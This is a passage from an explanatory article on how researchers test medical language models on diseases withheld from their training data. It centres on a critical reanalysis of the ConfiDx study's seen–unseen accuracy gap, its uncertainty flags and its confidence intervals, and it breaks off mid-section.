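# Testing medical language models on diseases absent from their training data

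## What it means for a disease to be absent from training data

A medical language model is a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, that people use for medical work such as diagnosis. It takes in a description of a patient, often a hospital note or a list of symptoms, and returns one or more likely diseases. Developers can improve it with examples of patients whose diagnosis doctors already know, but those examples never cover every disease. *RareDxR1* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of rare diseases at 7,000 to 10,000, and many diseases in the 22,896 case notes it uses have only one record. A model in clinical use will eventually be given a patient whose disease had no example in its training. Some studies test this situation by withholding whole diseases from training, or by finding diseases that were missing from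 it, and then measuring how often the model still names them.

In such a test, an unseen disease is one with no examples in a stated part of the model's training data, and a seen disease is one with examples in that part. The choice of part matters because a model goes through several rounds of training on different material, and a disease missing from one round can be common in another.

### How a medical language model is made

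In pretraining, developers first train a model on a very large, general body of text, which almost always mentions any disease that has a name. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of task examples, such as several thousand clinical notes, each paired with its diagnosis. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the model gives the right answer more often for notes of a certain kind. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model.

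The prompt, which is the written instruction that comes with the case, can also change a model's answers without changing its weights. So can retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or a set of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. A model with a search tool can therefore use a description of a disease that was absent from its training data.

Studies differ widely in which of these steps they use. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed the field up to mid-2024 and counted 278 diagnostic studies that relied on prompts, over 60% of the total, and 49 that fine-tuned a model on medical text. In nearly all of the prompt-based studies, pretraining is the only relevant training, and outsiders can seldom inspect the data used for it. Other developers combine several steps. RareSeek-R1, the model in *A Specialized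 Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), starts from the general model DeepSeek-R1 and goes through three stages, the first of which uses written tasks and answers to add knowledge of rare diseases.

Wilson's disease is an inherited disorder in which copper builds up in the liver and brain. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own notes, and none of them describe a patient with Wilson's disease, the disease is unseen with respect to fine-tuning. But the pretraining text will have contained many pages about the copper buildup, tremor and liver damage, so the fine-tuned model can still name the disease and connect it with the right signs. It has not been trained to get from this hospital's notes to that diagnosis. A disease can also be only partly absent from the fine-tuning data. Jiang and colleagues trained their model on facts about diseases separately from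 patient cases, so a model trained this way may have seen facts about a disease without seeing any cases of it.

Conversely, some things that are common on hospital wards are missing from general text. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how often clinical jargon terms appeared together with their meanings in pretraining text. One hospital abbreviation, AVSS, never appeared with its meaning in two widely used collections, and every model evaluated except Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed the question about it. Across the terms in one test set, the estimated counts correlated with accuracy at between 0.56 and 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Larger models also kept decent accuracy on terms with relatively few examples. This evidence concerns abbreviations, not diseases, but it makes it likely that pretraining exposure is a matter of degree, and that two diseases equally unseen in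 fine-tuning can differ greatly in how much the model learned about them beforehand.

### Why ordinary accuracy scores leave the question open

Models now routinely score well on standard cases. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, a team led by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 published clinical cases. The team gave the models each patient's age, sex and symptoms first, then added examination findings and laboratory results, and medical students graded the answers at each step. Given all the information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*. The models did far worse at the opening step, the differential diagnosis, where a doctor lists the diseases that could explain the early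 findings. Every model failed to give an appropriate list more than 80% of the time.

HealthDay (2026) reports the final-diagnosis result differently, as failure rates below 0.40. That is compatible with 90% correct, but 0.40 would be an oddly high limit to give for a failure rate of 0.10, so the two figures probably count different things. The models date from 2025 and earlier. On the study's combined score for clinical reasoning, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest, at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, at 64%.

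All 29 cases concern known diseases, and the graders marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard medical reference work. Pretraining text almost certainly covered every one of those diseases. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had prior exposure to the cases themselves, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The presence of test cases or their answers in training data is called contamination. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *LiveClin* that contamination and outdated medical knowledge both inflate scores on fixed medical benchmarks.

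So a score of 90% combines at least two abilities. A model can get a case right because its training included many similar patients, or because it can apply a description of the disease to a patient unlike any in its training. The difference doesn't matter for a patient with a well-documented illness, but only the second ability helps a patient whose disease had no training cases, and it can't be estimated from the ordinary score.

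Testing a model on new cases helps with contamination but doesn't ensure that the diseases are absent from its training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that 84% of 38 models scored lower on cases from after their training cutoff, the date after which nothing published can be in a model's training data. Those cases could still have involved diseases described before the cutoff.

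### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Researchers call a test in-distribution when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, usually through a random split of one dataset. In an out-of-distribution test, the test cases differ from the training cases in some systematic way. The term doesn't specify how they differ, which causes a lot of confusion.

The easiest test, called the in-distribution case, uses new patients with diseases that the training data covers well. For example, researchers might set aside a fifth of one hospital's notes, train the model on the rest, and have it diagnose the patients in the notes they set aside.

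Testing a model at a new hospital, also called external validation, exposes it to different patients and to notes that differ in style and length, but the diseases are often the same. If accuracy falls, the cause may be only unfamiliar formatting.

A disease's rarity in the population doesn't reliably indicate whether it is absent from a training set, since developers can collect rare cases on purpose. Jiang and colleagues did so. In their main rare-disease test, 973 of the 1,025 cases involved a disease with at least one training case, and the other 52 involved diseases with none.

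Only a test on unseen diseases removes the disease itself, and only from the part of the training data that the researchers name. A rare disease at a new hospital may also be unseen, and then researchers can't tell which of the three caused a drop in accuracy. Jiang and colleagues label notes from a different source "OOD" and report unseen diseases separately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis*, keep separate test sets for new patients, another hospital and six unseen diseases. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis by Composition*, make the cleanest separation by scoring the same outside patients twice, once with the disease in training and once without it.

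Readers can easily mistake one of these tests for another, as the case of MedFound shows. *A generalist medical language model for disease diagnosis assistance* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) introduced this model, which has 176 billion weights. Its developers pretrained it on medical text and real clinical records, then fine-tuned it to imitate how physicians reason towards a diagnosis, partly on reasoning it generated itself. They then trained it further to align its answers with standard clinical practice.

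The developers tested MedFound across eight medical specialties in three settings: common diseases (in-distribution), external validation (out-of-distribution) and rare diseases (which they call long-tailed). MedFound did better than the other language models and the specialised diagnostic models in all three.

This is a good result for MedFound, but none of the three settings by itself tests the model on unseen diseases. The common-disease setting measures performance on new patients with familiar illnesses, and external validation uses patients from a different source. The rare-disease setting comes closest, but it covers a long tail of diseases that each have few cases, rather than none. A test on unseen diseases would have to score only the rare diseases that had no cases in fine-tuning. Even these could have appeared in pretraining. For most general models, the pretraining data on a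 disease is mainly published text, but MedFound's also included patient records, so a disease missing from its fine-tuning set could still have had actual patients in pretraining.

It also matters whether a result compares a model with its competitors or measures how much its score drops on unseen diseases. A model can beat every competitor in all three settings and still score thirty points lower on unseen diseases than on common ones, because the competitors' scores may drop just as much.

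### Ways to make sure a disease is absent

Researchers have five main ways to secure the absence, and each of them buys a different guarantee.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold a group of diseases from fine-tuning | No fine-tuning case carries one of these diagnoses | Pretraining text still describes the diseases, and they may be harder than the rest |
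| Withhold one disease at a time and retrain | Every disease takes a turn as the unseen one, so no single choice of diseases decides the result | Pretraining, again; each disease also costs a full training run |
| Group test diseases by their number of training cases | Each disease has a known count, including zero, with no retraining | Nobody chose the zero group at random, and its diseases may be rarer and harder |
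| Invent a disease | No text about it existed before the researchers wrote it | Invented medicine may not behave like real medicine, and later models may train on the published test |
| Use diseases described after the training cutoff | Training text cannot contain the published description | Older reports may describe the same illness without its name, and cases are few |

The first three methods in the table deal with patient cases, and the last two with pretraining data. No method provides both many real patients and a guarantee that the disease was absent from pretraining. Results from different rows therefore measure somewhat different things, even when the papers all use the word "unseen".

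Each method also depends on checking that the disease is really gone, which takes more than deleting a label. Patients often have more than one illness, so if researchers remove every note whose main diagnosis is cirrhosis, the model will still train on notes about heart patients who also have cirrhosis. For this reason, Hou and colleagues, who work with liver scans, count a disease as unseen only if the model received no labels for it and no scan containing it, whatever else the scan showed.

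A disease can also be wrongly counted as absent because it has more than one name. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) groups the diseases in two test sets by how often each name occurs in its training text, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing but otherwise requiring an exact match. It finds 194 of the 403 diseases in one set and 483 of the 1,337 in the other, and counts the rest as unseen. The paper notes that this matching is only surface-level. Wilson's disease is also called hepatolenticular degeneration, and a test case with the longer name would count as unseen even if the shorter one appeared often in the training text. Such errors put seen diseases in the unseen group, which would tend to make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

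### Measuring the difference

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's answer is correct. Since doctors work with lists of candidate diagnoses, many studies also report top-k recall (often written Recall@k), the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the model's first k suggestions. Recall@1 equals accuracy when only the first suggestion counts as the model's answer.

The seen–unseen gap is a model's accuracy on seen diseases minus its accuracy on unseen diseases. In a hypothetical test, researchers run a fine-tuned model and its base model on 200 cases of diseases that were in the fine-tuning data and 50 cases of diseases that were not.

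| Model and measure | Seen diseases | Unseen diseases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, first suggestion | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 20 points |
| Fine-tuned model, top five | 150 of 200 (75%) | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 points |
| Base model, first suggestion | 80 of 200 (40%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 10 points |

The top row alone suggests that the missing training cases cost the model 20 points. The base model tells against that reading. It had no fine-tuning on either group, and it already did 10 points worse on the diseases that the researchers happened to withhold, so those diseases were harder for it from the start. A second quantity helps here, the gain over the base model, which is the accuracy of the adapted model minus the accuracy of its base model on the same cases. The gain is 20 points on seen diseases and 10 points on unseen ones, and the pieces fit together exactly:

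gap after fine-tuning = gap before fine-tuning + (gain on seen diseases − gain on unseen diseases)

or 20 = 10 + (20 − 10). Only the part in brackets is a candidate for the effect of absence. Fine-tuning also helped with the unseen diseases in this example, which a reader of the 20-point gap would never guess. With 50 unseen cases all of these figures are rough, and each needs a confidence interval, a range that expresses how far chance could have moved it.

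These tests depend on judging whether an answer is correct, which is harder because a disease may have an abbreviation, an old name and several spellings. Jiang and colleagues built a thesaurus from Orphanet (a database of rare diseases), OMIM (a catalogue of genetic disorders) and the ICD (the International Classification of Diseases), and accept any listed synonym. In *RareAgents* (2024), a second language model, GPT-4o, receives the correct diagnosis and the ten predictions and returns the rank of the match, or "No" if there is none. In other studies, physicians grade the answers, but their rules differ. The physicians in *Interpretable Differential Diagnosis with Dual-Inference Large Language Models* (2024) accepted a synonym or a subtype of the true disease, while those in *Performance of ChatGPT-4o and Four Open-Source Large Language Models in Generating Diagnoses* accepted a synonym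 or a broader category.

In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of matching method matters, which few studies have done, by grading the same answers twice. On 370 cases, a model judge with a list of disease aliases counted 217 of their system's first suggestions as correct (58.6%), while matching by exact OMIM number counted 207 (55.9%). For the same language model without their additions, the counts were 130 and 127. The stricter method therefore reduced the measured improvement from 23.5 to 21.6 percentage points.

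Two points is small next to an improvement of that size, but it would be a large share of a five-point gap between seen and unseen diseases. Strict matching may also affect the two groups differently. Fine-tuning trains a model to write the exact labels of the seen diseases but not those of the unseen ones, so for an unseen disease it may well answer "hepatolenticular degeneration" where the answer key has "Wilson's disease". A grader who compares only the strings will mark this correct diagnosis wrong, which will widen the gap.

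## ConfiDx: six diseases withheld from training on hospital notes

Zhou and colleagues, a team led from the University of Minnesota, fine-tuned the ConfiDx models mainly to recognise when a note contains too little evidence for a firm diagnosis. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2025. As one of several checks, they tested the models on six diseases that they had withheld only from fine-tuning.

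### Choosing the diseases and preparing the notes

The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records on nearly 300,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, from 2008 to 2019. The team covered three specialties: endocrinology (hormone disorders, such as diabetes), cardiology (the heart) and hepatology (the liver). They started with every disease in these specialties that has a code in the American version of the ICD, and kept the 18 that had clear diagnostic criteria with at least two rules and were the primary diagnosis in at least one of the notes they had selected.

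The team withheld the six of the 18 diseases that had few notes, and used their 409 notes as a separate test set called MIMIC-U. It randomly split the 24,367 notes for the other 12 diseases 7:1:2, into 17,057 for training, 2,436 for validation (checks during development) and 4,874 for an in-distribution test.

A supplementary note lists all 18 diseases, but the main text doesn't name the six in MIMIC-U. It names acute liver failure as one of the 12 training diseases. Knowing the six would help readers judge how hard the test is, because a withheld disease is easier to diagnose if it closely resembles a training disease.

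Hospital notes often state the diagnosis, and a list of drugs can reveal it almost as clearly. The team therefore removed the current diagnosis from every note and, where applicable, the medication and discharge details. Otherwise, the test would have been much easier. *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark also built from MIMIC-IV, found that models without further training mostly extract diagnoses already named in the record, and that their performance collapses when they have to infer one.

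Half of the notes are harder still, because the team masked some of the evidence in them. The team first collected official diagnostic criteria, such as the American Diabetes Association's criteria for type 1 diabetes. A group of cooperating language models then marked the passages in each note that met a criterion, and people annotated a sample of notes to check the marking. The team left the evidence complete in half of the notes and masked part of it in the rest, so that those notes no longer met the criteria for a confident diagnosis. Medical experts reviewed the masked notes to make sure that the underlying diagnosis hadn't changed. A model can still identify the right disease from a masked note, but it has less evidence to use.

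### Fine-tuning on diagnostic criteria

The team fine-tuned four open models with 70 billion weights each. LLaMA-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1-70B are general models, while BioLLaMA-70B and Med42-70B had already received extra medical training. All four descend from Meta's Llama models, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated models would be. They are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

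Each training example contained a note, an instruction and the desired output. The team split the work into four tasks: name the disease, cite the evidence for it, decide whether that evidence is sufficient, and state what is missing if it isn't. The evidence links each diagnostic criterion to a passage in the note. For example, one criterion for diabetes lists polyuria (passing too much urine), excessive thirst and unexplained weight loss, and a matching passage describes ten months of polyuria and a loss of 15 kg. In a case of acute liver failure, the fine-tuned LLaMA model named the disease but flagged one criterion, no history of cirrhosis, as unmet. The patient might instead have had long-standing cirrhosis that suddenly worsened.

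For the fine-tuning itself the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where B and A are two thin matrices that the training adjusts, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the strength of the correction. The team used r = 8 and α = 16, so the correction counts double. In a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, this means training 128,000 new numbers and leaving 64 million old ones alone. Most of what the model learned in pretraining, including what it learned about the six withheld diseases, should therefore still be there afterwards.

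Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning could help with unseen diseases because it taught the models to use their internal knowledge together with diagnostic criteria. On this account, a model that has practised checking notes against the criteria for 12 diseases can do the same with criteria it remembers for another disease. Alternatively, the models may just have got used to long, messy notes and the required answer format. Separating these explanations would require fine-tuning a model on the same notes without the criteria and testing it on MIMIC-U. The team removed one training task at a time and found that every task contributed to performance, but the main text doesn't report these results separately for the unseen diseases.

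### Accuracy on seen and unseen diseases

On the 12 seen diseases, the base models named the right disease for about one in five notes (0.197 to 0.218). Fine-tuning raised these scores by more than 68.3%. On the six unseen diseases, the fine-tuned models scored between 0.263 (BioLLaMA-70B) and 0.294 (DeepSeek-R1-70B), 28.4% to 41.8% higher than their base models.

These percentages are relative to different starting points, so a rise of 41.8% doesn't mean 41.8 more correct diagnoses per hundred notes. The table below gives the absolute scores. Entries with an asterisk are calculated from the published figures.

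| Test set | Diseases | Notes | Base models | Fine-tuned models | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen diseases, same hospital | 12 | 4,874 | 0.197 to 0.218 | at least 0.33* | at least 0.13* |
| Unseen diseases, same hospital (MIMIC-U) | 6 | 409 | about 0.19 to 0.23* | 0.263 to 0.294 | about 0.06 to 0.09* |
| Seen diseases, second hospital (UMN-CDR) | 11 | 908 | – | – | 0.162 to 0.186 |

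A gain of 0.06 to 0.09 on 409 notes means 24 to 35 more correct diagnoses, so few that one or two of the six diseases could account for most of them. The published confidence intervals, such as 0.257 to 0.270, are much too narrow for a test set of this size.

BioLLaMA-70B allows the closest estimate of the gap between seen and unseen diseases, because the text gives its base score on seen diseases and its fine-tuned score on unseen ones. Its base score on seen diseases was 0.197, so after fine-tuning it scored at least 0.332 on them. It scored 0.263 on unseen diseases after fine-tuning, a gap of at least 0.069.

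Before fine-tuning, BioLLaMA scored about the same on the seen and unseen diseases. The team lists the four relative gains on MIMIC-U without making clear which belongs to which model, but BioLLaMA's must lie between 28.4% and 41.8%. Its base score on the unseen diseases was therefore between 0.185 and 0.205, compared with 0.197 on the seen ones, so the gap was between −0.008 and 0.012. Nearly all of the final gap arose because fine-tuning helped more with the diseases it covered.

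The MIMIC-U diseases were little or no harder for the base models than the diseases used in training. This partly answers the objection that they might have been harder from the start, but a score of 0.2 is so low that it may hide differences in difficulty. For example, a model can fail on one disease because it can't follow the note, which training can fix, and on another because the illness resembles several others, which training may not fix.

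In another experiment, the team kept only a tenth of the training notes, about 1,700, and repeated them until the training set was back to its full size. Accuracy after training on this set was 0.278, apparently on the ordinary test set. The fully trained models scored about the same on diseases for which they had no training notes. Fine-tuning on other diseases therefore helped, perhaps as much as fine-tuning on a small, repetitive set of notes about the tested diseases, though the comparison is loose because the two scores come from different diseases.

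### A new disease compared with a new hospital

The team also tested the models on notes from the University of Minnesota's records, called UMN-CDR. These notes cover 11 of the 12 training diseases, all but acute liver failure, with at most 100 notes for each. UMN-CDR tests the models on familiar diseases at a new hospital, whereas MIMIC-U uses new diseases from the same hospital as the training notes.

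Fine-tuning raised accuracy at the second hospital by 0.162 to 0.186, depending on the model. The calculated gain on the unseen diseases was 0.06 to 0.09, between a third and a half as much. The gain at the second hospital exceeded the calculated minimum of 0.13 at the first, so there is no evidence in the published numbers that fine-tuning helped less on another hospital's notes.

This suggests that the models had learned something about the 12 diseases themselves, more than one hospital's writing habits. If fine-tuning had mainly taught them to read the Boston hospital's notes, they should have gained more on MIMIC-U, but they gained less. The MIMIC-U notes came from the same hospital and were nearly the same length as those for the training diseases (1,686 words on average, against 1,640).

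The comparison is imperfect, partly because the Minnesota notes are much shorter, averaging 955 words. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the base models' poor performance to irrelevant material in the notes, such as past illnesses, and shorter notes may contain less of it. The second hospital's test also has a more even mix of diseases than the ordinary test because it is limited to 100 notes per disease. The large gain there therefore doesn't prove that a change of hospital is harmless in general, but it makes it hard to argue that the smaller gain on MIMIC-U reflects a general weakness on unfamiliar notes.

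The team didn't test ConfiDx on unseen diseases at a second hospital. A hospital would face this combination if it bought a model trained elsewhere and then admitted a patient with a disease outside the training set.

### Recognising when the evidence is insufficient

The results on uncertainty at first look much better than those on diagnosis. For the seen diseases, the best base model flagged 0.057 of the uncertain notes as uncertain, while the fine-tuned models flagged 0.594 to 0.658. For the unseen diseases, the average rose about tenfold, from 0.046 to 0.471.

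But a model can raise this score just by flagging more notes, whether or not they deserve it. The team therefore also gives an F1 score, which combines the share of uncertain notes flagged (recall, R) with the share of flags that are correct (precision, P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

By the team's formulas, their first measure is the same as recall, so precision can be calculated from the two published numbers. The last column of the table shows this calculated precision. The values for the second hospital and the unseen diseases are approximate because they are calculated from averages over the four models.

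| Test | Uncertain notes flagged | F1 | Precision (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen diseases, same hospital | 0.594 to 0.658 | 0.644 to 0.709 | about 0.70 to 0.77 |
| Seen diseases, second hospital | 0.497 | 0.569 | about 0.67 |
| Unseen diseases, same hospital | 0.471 | 0.497 | about 0.53 |
| Tossing a coin for each note | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The table includes a coin flip as a baseline because half of the notes in each test set are uncertain by design. On the unseen diseases, the fine-tuned models on average did no better than the coin flip. They flagged about 96 of the 204 uncertain notes, but also about 87 of the 205 notes with complete evidence. The increase from 0.046 to 0.471 in the share of uncertain notes flagged therefore seems to come mostly from the models flagging notes more often. They had learned that notes can be inadequate, but not how to tell which notes were inadequate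 for a disease they hadn't trained on.

The experiments with less training data fit this explanation. A model trained on a tenth of the notes without repetition flagged 0.147 of the uncertain notes, while one trained on a tenth of the notes repeated to the full training length flagged 0.533. Diagnostic accuracy rose much less, from 0.239 to 0.278. Repetition adds no new medical information, so the extra flags probably came from longer training on the task.

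Some ability carried over to the unseen diseases. For uncertain notes, the models also had to state which evidence was missing, which is much harder to get right by luck. The fine-tuned models scored between 0.142 and 0.187 on this for unseen diseases and between 0.214 and 0.245 for seen ones, while the base models averaged only 0.017 on the ordinary test. (The paper also gives 0.142 as the average for the unseen diseases, which can't be right if it is the lowest of four differing scores.) So the fine-tuned models sometimes identified the missing criterion for a disease with no training notes, though in fewer than one case in five.

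*The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, credits ConfiDx with making language models more useful in the clinic by training them to recognise cases with limited data. The results support this claim for the 12 training diseases but not for diseases outside the training set, where a doctor would have little reason to trust a warning from the model, or the absence of one.

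### What clinicians made of the same notes

Low scores on MIMIC-U could mean that nobody could have named the disease from the notes, because the team had removed the diagnosis and the drugs and hidden part of the evidence. To compare the models with doctors, the team drew 200 notes from MIMIC-U, keeping each disease's share of the notes the same, and gave them to two groups of clinicians with internet access. One group, two experts from hepatology and emergency medicine, agreed on a joint answer for each note and got 162 of the 200 right (81%).

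So most of the notes could be diagnosed. Unlike the models, the clinicians could look up criteria and were already familiar with these diseases, so their score is best taken as a rough measure of how much information the notes still contained. No fine-tuned model scored above 0.294 on the full set of 409, so the models missed many cases that had enough evidence in the notes for a diagnosis. The study has no matching clinician score for the 12 seen diseases, so it can't show whether clinicians also found the withheld ones harder.

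In the second part of the exercise, the team gave the LLaMA-3.1-70B version of ConfiDx the clinicians' diagnosis for each case and asked for its own. The model agreed with the clinicians in 148 of the 162 cases they had diagnosed correctly and in 10 of the 38 they had diagnosed incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it used the human answer as a reference and didn't merely copy it.

A score of 0.294 on all 409 notes is about 120 correct answers, so the model can't have reached all 148 of those diagnoses without the suggestions. It accepted 91% of the right suggestions but only 26% of the wrong ones, which would be very unlikely if it had learned nothing about the diseases. It seems that the models had often learned enough to recognise the right diagnosis when it was suggested, but failed to produce it themselves. The team didn't run the same exercise with a base model, so the models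 may have learned all of this during pretraining.

The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy didn't rise substantially after they saw the model's output, even though it had disagreed with 28 of their 38 mistakes. They did improve on the other tasks, by 10.7% in recognising uncertainty, 14.6% in explaining the diagnosis and 26.3% in explaining the uncertainty. The improvement in recognising uncertainty is odd if the model's own flags were close to chance on these diseases. The model may have flagged uncertainty better once it had a plausible diagnosis to check against, since the criteria for sufficient evidence depend on the disease.

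### Withholding diseases because they have few notes

The team chose the six diseases because they had few notes, so withholding them removed almost no training data. The choice is also somewhat realistic, since the diseases for which a hospital lacks labelled notes are mostly the ones it seldom sees.

The choice of withheld diseases makes the gap between seen and unseen diseases hard to interpret. The 12 training diseases had on average about 1,420 training notes each. The six withheld diseases had about 68 notes each before any split, so if the team had included them and used the same 7:1:2 split, each would have contributed only about 48 notes to training. The study therefore compares diseases that had no training notes with diseases that mostly had many. To isolate the effect of absence, it would have had to compare training on no notes about a disease with training on the 48 or so available.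 Nobody measured this effect, and it is probably smaller than the published gap, because a model trained on 48 notes about a disease would most likely still have done worse on it than on one with 1,420.

A disease may be rare as a primary diagnosis because few people have it, because doctors usually treat it outside hospital, or because they tend to record it as a complication of something else. Any of these reasons could also make its notes unusual. The similar base scores suggest that the six diseases weren't much harder overall, but can't show whether training would have helped as much with them as it did with the other 12.

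Choosing the withheld diseases at random would have solved most of these problems. Some common diseases would then have been in the unseen group, with enough notes for a precise score, and the team could have trained a second model that included them. The training set would have been smaller, possibly much smaller if a few of the 12 diseases supplied most of the notes.

The study also tested only one of the 18,564 ways to choose six diseases from 18. Another choice might have produced a gap twice as large or none at all. Comparing the four models doesn't show how much the gap depends on this choice, because all of them were tested on the same six diseases.

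### Whether the robustness is "fair"

Zhou and colleagues describe the models as showing "fair robustness" on diseases absent from the training data, in diagnosis, in recognising uncertainty and in explaining both. For diagnosis, this is defensible if "fair" means moderate. All four models improved on the unseen diseases, although fine-tuning on 12 diseases could have led them to diagnose every case as one of those 12. The claim is weakest for recognising uncertainty, where the averages are no better than chance.

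The study also showed robustness only for diseases with clear diagnostic criteria that include at least two rules. The team took these criteria from the published guidelines of professional associations. The six withheld diseases are therefore among the better-documented ones, and they almost certainly appeared many times in the base models' pretraining data. The result has little bearing on diseases that have no agreed criteria or are newly described.

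The six diseases may also have been mentioned in the fine-tuning notes. The team withheld notes by diagnosis, and the main text describes no search for the same diseases elsewhere in the training notes, such as in a patient's history. If any remaining mentions helped the model, they would have made the unseen diseases look easier to diagnose than they were.

The team argues that this kind of robustness matters in practice because experts can't annotate notes for every disease, so a method that draws on a model's existing knowledge saves money, especially where resources are scarce. That is a good reason to want the effect, even a small one, because a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its common diseases gets a few extra correct diagnoses on the others without annotating notes for them. But the fine-tuned models were wrong on at least seven in ten of the MIMIC-U notes, so a hospital couldn't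 rely on them to diagnose the diseases it had no labels for.

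## Computing a confidence interval for the gap between seen and unseen diseases

BioLLaMA-70B, one of the fine-tuned ConfiDx models, scored at least 0.069 lower on the six diseases withheld from its fine-tuning than on the 12 it had trained on. Other patients or other diseases would have given a different gap. A 95% confidence interval expresses this variation as a range, calculated so that 95% of the ranges from repeated samples would contain the true gap. Its width depends heavily on whether the calculation allows only for different patients or also for different diseases.

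### Redrawing the test set

Researchers can seldom collect a second test set just to see how much a score varies. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced a substitute called the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the one the researchers already have. One of Efron's examples was the error rate of a simple classifier, which is close to the use here. The most common version, the percentile bootstrap, works like this for a test of n notes:

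1. Mark each of the model's answers as right (1) or wrong (0).
2. Draw n notes at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some notes come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
3. Calculate the accuracy on the drawn notes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Sort the accuracies and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains spans the 95% interval.

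Every redraw reuses the marked answers, so the model doesn't have to run again and thousands of redraws take seconds. Zhou and colleagues used 200. That leaves only five values in each 2.5% tail, so each end of the interval depends on the fifth or sixth most extreme redraw and would move if the procedure were repeated. For a score of 0.263 on 409 notes, each end would typically be off by about 0.004. With 10,000 redraws, each tail has 250 values and the error falls to about 0.0006. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used 10,000 throughout *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* for this reason.

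### Formulas for a single score

For plain accuracy, a formula gives nearly the same answer without any redrawing:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of notes. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true score. In a large sample, the measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true score 95% of the time. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin of error takes four times as many notes.

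In small tests the formula breaks down. If a model gets none of ten cases right, p is 0 and the formula returns an interval from 0 to 0, as though the model could never succeed. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since every redraw contains only wrong answers. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. It uses the standard error implied by each candidate accuracy, whereas the Wald interval uses a single standard error estimated from the data. The table compares the two formulas.

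| Result | Simple formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 correct | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0.278 |
| 1 of 10 correct | −0.086 to 0.286 | 0.018 to 0.404 |
| 20 of 50 correct | 0.264 to 0.536 | 0.276 to 0.538 |
| 0.263 on 409 notes | 0.220 to 0.306 | 0.223 to 0.308 |

Bowyer and colleagues used simulations to measure how often each kind of interval contains the true accuracy. They generated tens of thousands of artificial test sets of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap intervals were also too narrow, while the Wilson interval performed well at every size.

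Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the simple approach and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most evaluations. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because Miller is writing about tests with many questions and Bowyer and colleagues about tests with fewer than a few hundred. The choice of formula hardly matters for 409 notes, as the last row of the table shows, but it does matter for an individual disease, which may have only ten or twenty.

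### The published ConfiDx intervals

The article gives BioLLaMA-70B's accuracy on the unseen diseases as 0.263, with a 95% interval of 0.257 to 0.270. According to its statistics section, the team drew 200 resamples of the test set, each the same size as the original. Resampling the 409 notes this way, with each note as one unit, should give a wider interval, close to the 0.220 to 0.306 in the table.

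This is a calculation from the published score and the number of notes, but it needs very little else. The published margin is about 0.0065 on either side, while the calculated one is 0.043, between six and seven times as large. To get a margin of 0.0065, the team would have needed

n = 1.96² × 0.263 × 0.737 / 0.0065² ≈ 17,600

independent notes, 43 times as many as it had. The low number of redraws can't account for this, because an error of about 0.004 at each end is far smaller than the missing 0.036.

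The intervals for the seen diseases point to the same problem. Before fine-tuning, BioLLaMA-70B scored 0.197 on the 4,874 test notes for those diseases. The published interval is 0.190 to 0.205, while the formula gives 0.186 to 0.208. The published interval is also slightly wider than the one for the 409 notes, although the larger test set should have made it nearly four times narrower.

The May 2025 preprint has the same intervals and the same description of the method, and neither version's main text explains the difference. The scores may well be right, but the intervals don't measure how much the scores would vary with other patients. A reader who trusted the intervals would be far too confident about every comparison on the unseen diseases. Intervals in this field are often too narrow, though seldom by this much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*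 (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small, while the published margin for the 409 notes is about 85% too small.

### From two scores to a gap

The seen–unseen gap is a difference between two scores from separate sets of patients, and chance affects both. Their standard errors combine as squares:

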